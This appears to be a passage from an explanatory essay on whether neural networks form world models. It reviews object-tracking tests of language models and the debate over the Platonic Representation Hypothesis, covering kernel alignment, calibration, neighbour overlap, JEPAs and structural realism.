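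The taxi networks fit this description well, and so does the Othello network with its late-game shortcuts. But almost any mixture of success and failure would fit it too, so the hypothesis can't rule anything out without a way to measure how fractured a system is. The compression test could provide one. Networks that score 5% and 50% both fail the test, but the second has captured far more of the city's structure.

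Freeborn leaves language models for later because they raise two questions that people often confuse: whether a model understands language, and whether understanding language gives it an understanding of the world. The second question is close to the symbol grounding problem, but experiments can at least begin to address it by using cases where the text does not match the world.

### Newer and larger models

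Much of the evidence from 2026 concerns the answers large models give, and less of it concerns what happens inside them. Drożdż and Heilbron wrote short stories in which people carry objects from place to place, and asked 48 people and a range of models where an object ended up. People chose the right place 79.3% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell from 89% for one object in one location to 76% for three objects moving among three locations. Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) were almost always right, even with four objects.

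Model size mattered, but less than earlier studies had suggested. In the Pythia family, accuracy rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion, and models reached the human level at about 410 million. They did about as well when the objects had invented names or made no sense in the story, so they were not just guessing where such objects usually go. But each question was about where a single object ended up, so a model might be able to answer by finding the last place the story connected with that object, without keeping track of the whole scene.

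Following a chain of consequences appears to be harder. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a test called ENACT, in which an agent moves around an environment and handles objects. Frontier models performed near chance when they had to reason several steps ahead, while people remained highly accurate. In tests of agents that operate computers, models were fairly reliable at identifying the next state of the screen but much worse at planning a whole procedure. These tests require predicting the effects of actions, which the 2025 definition deliberately leaves out, so a model could have an accurate record of the present and still fail them. Such scores also go out of date within months. *CivWorldBench* (October 2026) tests newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on predicting events in a simulated world with several competing agents, and examines whether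 better predictions lead to better decisions.

Outsiders cannot easily examine such models more closely because the companies that own them do not release the weights. When Vafa and colleagues wanted to repeat their orbit experiment in 2025 with OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they could not fine-tune the models. Instead, they gave each model the path of a planet with ten values of the force and asked it to fill in the other 440. Most of the answers were poor. However, the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, and Newton's law appeared many times in the training data of all three models. The models may therefore have failed to recognise where the law applied, rather than lacked it.

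## Whether different networks converge on the same representation

Another way to investigate whether a network represents the world is to compare it with other networks. If networks trained on different data develop the same internal structure, an obvious possible explanation is that the data reflect the same world. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that the representations of two networks trained on the same pictures may match because both networks have learned the quirks of that collection. A match between networks trained on different collections is better evidence, and a match between a network trained only on pictures and one trained only on text is better still.

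### Comparing similarities instead of vectors

Unit 12 in one network does not correspond to unit 12 in another, and the layers being compared may differ in size. Researchers therefore compare the similarities that each network assigns to the same pairs of inputs. A common measure of similarity is the dot product, which multiplies matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. The table of similarities for all pairs is the network's kernel, and kernel alignment measures how closely two kernels match.

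Here are three invented networks with two units each:

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector for cat | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| Vector for dog | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) | (0.96, 0.28) |
| Vector for truck | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Similarity of cat and dog | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Similarity of dog and truck | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| Similarity of cat and truck | 0 | 0 | 0 |

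Networks A and B assign different vectors to every animal and vehicle, but the similarity between any two items is the same in both networks because B's vectors are A's rotated by about 53 degrees. Network C shares two vectors with A, but its similarities differ from A's.

Whether A and C count as aligned depends on the measure. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap takes each input's k nearest neighbours in both networks and calculates what share of them coincide. With k = 1, cat's neighbour is dog, dog's is cat and truck's is dog in all three networks, so the overlap is 1. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also takes account of how large the similarities are. It adjusts each kernel so that every row and column averages zero, which gives two tables K and L, and then computes:

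CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

This is 1 for A and B but about 0.94 for A and C. Much of the dispute about convergence comes from this difference between matching on which things are close and matching on how close they are.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", whatever their training objective or type of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. In the hypothesis, pictures and texts are like shadows cast by the real world.

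Some of the evidence comes from earlier work, in which researchers joined the first layers of one network to the last layers of another with a simple learned map, and the combined network still worked. Huh and colleagues then compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks had more similar representations. They also gave Wikipedia pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more each caption's nearest neighbours in its representation overlapped with the corresponding picture's nearest neighbours in the vision models.

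The overlap reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is well above the value of about 0.01 expected by chance for 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, but Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three causes of convergence. First, each additional task a network must perform rules out some representations, so networks that perform many tasks have fewer to choose from. Second, a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Third, networks tend towards simple solutions, which keeps large networks from each finding a different complicated one. The two networks that drew the same skull with different internals don't contradict the argument about tasks, because each had only one picture to draw.

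The hypothesis claims that networks increasingly resemble each other, that they do so because they model the same statistics, and, most boldly, that these statistics capture the structure of reality. Alignment scores test the first claim directly, but the other two need further evidence.

### How much of the resemblance is chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger networks can look more alike even when they aren't. First, CKA is above zero even for unrelated vectors, and this chance similarity grows with the number of units relative to the number of inputs, so wider networks score higher. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks get more chances at a high score.

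Their correction is to shuffle the captions, so that pictures no longer go with their own captions, and to repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many shuffles produce a range of chance scores, and a threshold that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is:

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or 0 if this is negative

Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30. The calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.14, so the apparent gain from size is due to chance.

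Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. After calibration, CKA's correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. But the distances between neighbours differed across models, much as they did for networks A and C. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since networks with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours.

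*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore tests a global measure that ignores distances. It finds each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the items, and counts the links that two trees share. After calibration, this overlap also rose with capability, but the trend flattened when the lengths of the shared links had to agree as well.

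The links that the spanning trees share are weaker evidence of global convergence than they appear, because a spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that such links made up about 88% of those the trees shared, so comparing spanning trees mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour comparison.

Shi and colleagues also questioned the calibration. Chance CKA is higher in some layers than in others, and the layers where it is highest set the threshold for the best match, even if the real match is elsewhere. In one family of language models, calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, calibrated CKA still rose with size. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. That seems right,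 because the evidence for it is weaker than it was in 2024, but the correction that weakened it can itself create a decline.

They also suggest why networks might share neighbours but not distances. In a small idealised model, they prove that two training objectives can lead networks to learn the same relation between items but stretch the distances differently. The distances then have exactly the same order in both networks, but CKA stays below 1 however much data there is.

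### More pictures, less agreement

Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarser than it sounds. Ten neighbours among 1,024 items are the nearest 1%, and in a collection this small two networks may share a neighbour because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a car. In a large collection, the nearest neighbour in a vision model may be another car in the same pose. In a language model it may be a caption about the same make of car in any pose, so the two neighbours don't match even though both are sensible.

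They kept the original 1,024 items as queries and enlarged the collection in which the models looked for neighbours:

| Neighbours compared | Overlap among 1,024 items | Overlap among 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| The nearest one | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| The nearest 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

When Shi and colleagues compared the nearest 1% each time, or 150,000 neighbours among 15 million items, the overlap stayed stable. They attribute the collapse in overlap at least partly to the change of scale, since the ten nearest neighbours span a shorter distance in a denser collection. Koepke and colleagues would largely agree, because they argue that the models agree at a coarse scale but not at a fine one.

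Fine-grained agreement is possible under this measure. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the same enlarged collections. Some of these pairs are closely related, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, so their scores may be a high standard for a vision model paired with a language model. Still, the difference between 0.35 and 0.008 is hard to explain by these close relationships alone.

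The link between capability and similarity to the vision model also weakened. Among a million items, better language models no longer matched the vision model more closely on an item's 10 nearest neighbours, though they did on its nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 items. Among newer models, the earlier trend partly continued when capability was measured by a test closer to predicting text, but not when it was measured by a test of reasoning or knowledge.

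Short captions may also lower agreement, since they leave out most of what a picture shows. Huh and colleagues found that fuller captions improved alignment, and suggested that alignment is limited by how much information the two types of data share. When Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words, agreement rose at first but levelled off by 100 to 250 words. It reached 83–92% of the level between two vision models when measured with CKA, which a few broad differences dominate, but only 51–58% on the full ranking of similarities. For example, both kinds of model place cats far from trucks, but they arrange individual cats differently.

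### What the defenders reply

Alexei Efros, one of the paper's authors, had advised three of the four researchers who proposed the original hypothesis. He told Quanta Magazine in January 2026 that he thought they were wrong, and that there is a reason people visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogue. Phillip Isola, senior author on the 2024 paper, answered in the same article that scientists look for universals, and that cases where models converge explain more than cases where they don't. His defence predates the calibration study and the larger collections. His argument is a good reason to study the agreement, but it doesn't help establish how much agreement there is.

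Balestriero and LeCun (2026) offer a more technical defence in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) is trained on pairs of inputs to give both members of a pair similar vectors, without giving every input the same vector. If each pair consists of two observations of one scene, such as two photographs or two captions, the camera angle or wording differs within the pair and only the scene is common to both. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, under ideal conditions, a picture network and a text network trained separately in this way learn the same vectors up to a rotation, like networks A and B.

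Language models learn to predict a document's continuation from its beginning, and the two share an author's style and wording as well as a subject. On this account, language models align only partly with vision models because they learn the style and wording too. To test this, Balestriero and LeCun trained a JEPA and a next-token predictor on the same collection of texts about web images. The JEPA needed 21.6 million samples to reach the alignment that the next-token predictor reached with 900 million. A larger JEPA with 109 million parameters had an alignment score of 0.184, compared with 0.154 for a language model with 72 billion parameters.

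So at least some of the earlier gap came from how language models learn, not from a limit on what text can convey. But the 0.184 is again a coarse measure, because it is an overlap of 10 neighbours among 1,024 items. The theorem also assumes that each observation determines the scene completely, which, as they acknowledge, no caption does. And it replaces the original hypothesis with the more conditional claim that networks converge if their training pairs relate the same scenes in the same way. For the text network, this requires information about which two captions belong to one scene.

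### Whether the networks model the same statistics

Networks could resemble each other without having learned the same facts about their data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that randomly initialised models were more similar than trained ones. Similar architectures can therefore explain much of the similarity between language models. They less easily explain the similarity between an image model and a text model, which disappears when the captions are shuffled among the images.

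Huh and colleagues argued for shared statistics from an idealised world made of separate events. They considered contrastive learning, which trains a network to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. The best solution makes the similarity of two observations equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

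If dogs and leashes each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 5%, their PMI is log₂(0.05 / 0.01), or about 2.3. If they appeared together as often as chance predicts, in 1% of scenes, the PMI would be 0. Suppose every event has exactly one picture and one description. Pictures then occur together as often as the matching descriptions do, so both networks learn the same kernel.

Real data violates this assumption, because many captions can fit one picture and many pictures can fit one caption. Huh and colleagues gave the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a photograph. Koepke and colleagues found that neighbour overlap fell when they added captions per picture or pictures per caption. They consider this a weakness of the measure, which cannot distinguish real disagreement from unequal density.

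The best direct evidence that shared statistics lead to similar representations is a small study of colour. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in photographs, and separately by the representations of language models trained on text. Both arrangements roughly matched the layout of colours in human perception. The two sources are not fully independent, though, because people took the photographs and wrote the text.

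Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, point out that different datasets can share statistics about things that don't exist. English texts put "dragon" near "serpent" and "monster", Portuguese texts do the same with the Portuguese words, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents. Networks trained on any of these would represent dragons similarly. Ramidi and Scharp accept that independently trained networks share structure, but they distinguish this from the claim that the structure is accurate, and both from the claim that it describes reality at the most fundamental level, which they reject.

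### Whether the shared structure is the structure of reality

Landau and Keren distinguish a weaker reading of the hypothesis, that networks converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their data, from a stronger one, that networks recover the structure of reality. Huh and colleagues invite the stronger reading when they compare their idea to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth. But they also allow that an "event" in their argument may be only an index that links observations, in which case the hypothesis amounts to little more than the weaker reading.

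The objection to the stronger reading is that alignment cannot show what the shared states represent. A kernel records how a network groups its inputs, and the disjunction problem applies to this grouping as much as to a single state. If two networks both group a horse in poor light with dogs, their alignment goes up, although a person would say that both have made the same mistake. The score would also be the same whether the states represented dogs, pictures of dogs or what people write about dogs.

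Landau and Keren suggest that Gröger's result shows this problem in practice, because larger models offer more opportunities for accidental alignment. But accidental alignment is a different problem. Calibration removes similarity due to chance, yet two networks with a perfect calibrated score could still share the mistake about the horse. More usefully, Landau and Keren propose that researchers find out what the shared states do in a particular task and which later parts of the network use them, since according to functional theories this helps determine what the states represent.

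A structural realist would answer that the objection sets too high a standard. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) defines structural realism as the view that structures exist independently in nature and science discovers them. Bertrand Russell held that science reveals only the structure of reality, and in 1989 John Worrall used a similar idea to explain how science can progress even though it keeps abandoning its theories. For example, physicists kept Augustin Fresnel's equations for the reflection of light after they gave up the assumption he had derived them from, that light vibrates in an elastic ether. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) traces the idea to Henri Poincaré and Moritz Schlick, and describes structures as what survives when new theories replace old ones.

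If science can know only relations, then containing only relations is not a defect in a kernel. Two networks with different vectors but the same similarities would be like two theories with different entities but the same equations. Kernel alignment also avoids part of the objection to structural theories, that one can always find some pairing that makes two structures match. In kernel alignment the pairing is fixed, because each picture goes with its own caption.

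The answer gives no reason to think that the structure belongs to the world rather than to the people who describe it. Culcu notes that if networks discover real patterns, their representations should converge. But convergence doesn't prove that the patterns are real, because networks with the same biases, trained on human-produced data, might converge too. *Reality and Practice* accepts the convergence and the mathematics but attributes them to what the networks share. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, it treats categories as useful compressions that grow out of human practice under physical constraints, so networks converge on a system of use that could itself change. Every alignment score so far fits this reading as well as the realist one.

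Fresnel's equations are credible because they correctly predicted how light behaves, and a kernel shared across networks would need to pass a similar test. Agreement between the networks does not show that it would pass. Several networks that represented orbits as ellipses might align almost perfectly and still all make wrong predictions once a new force acted.
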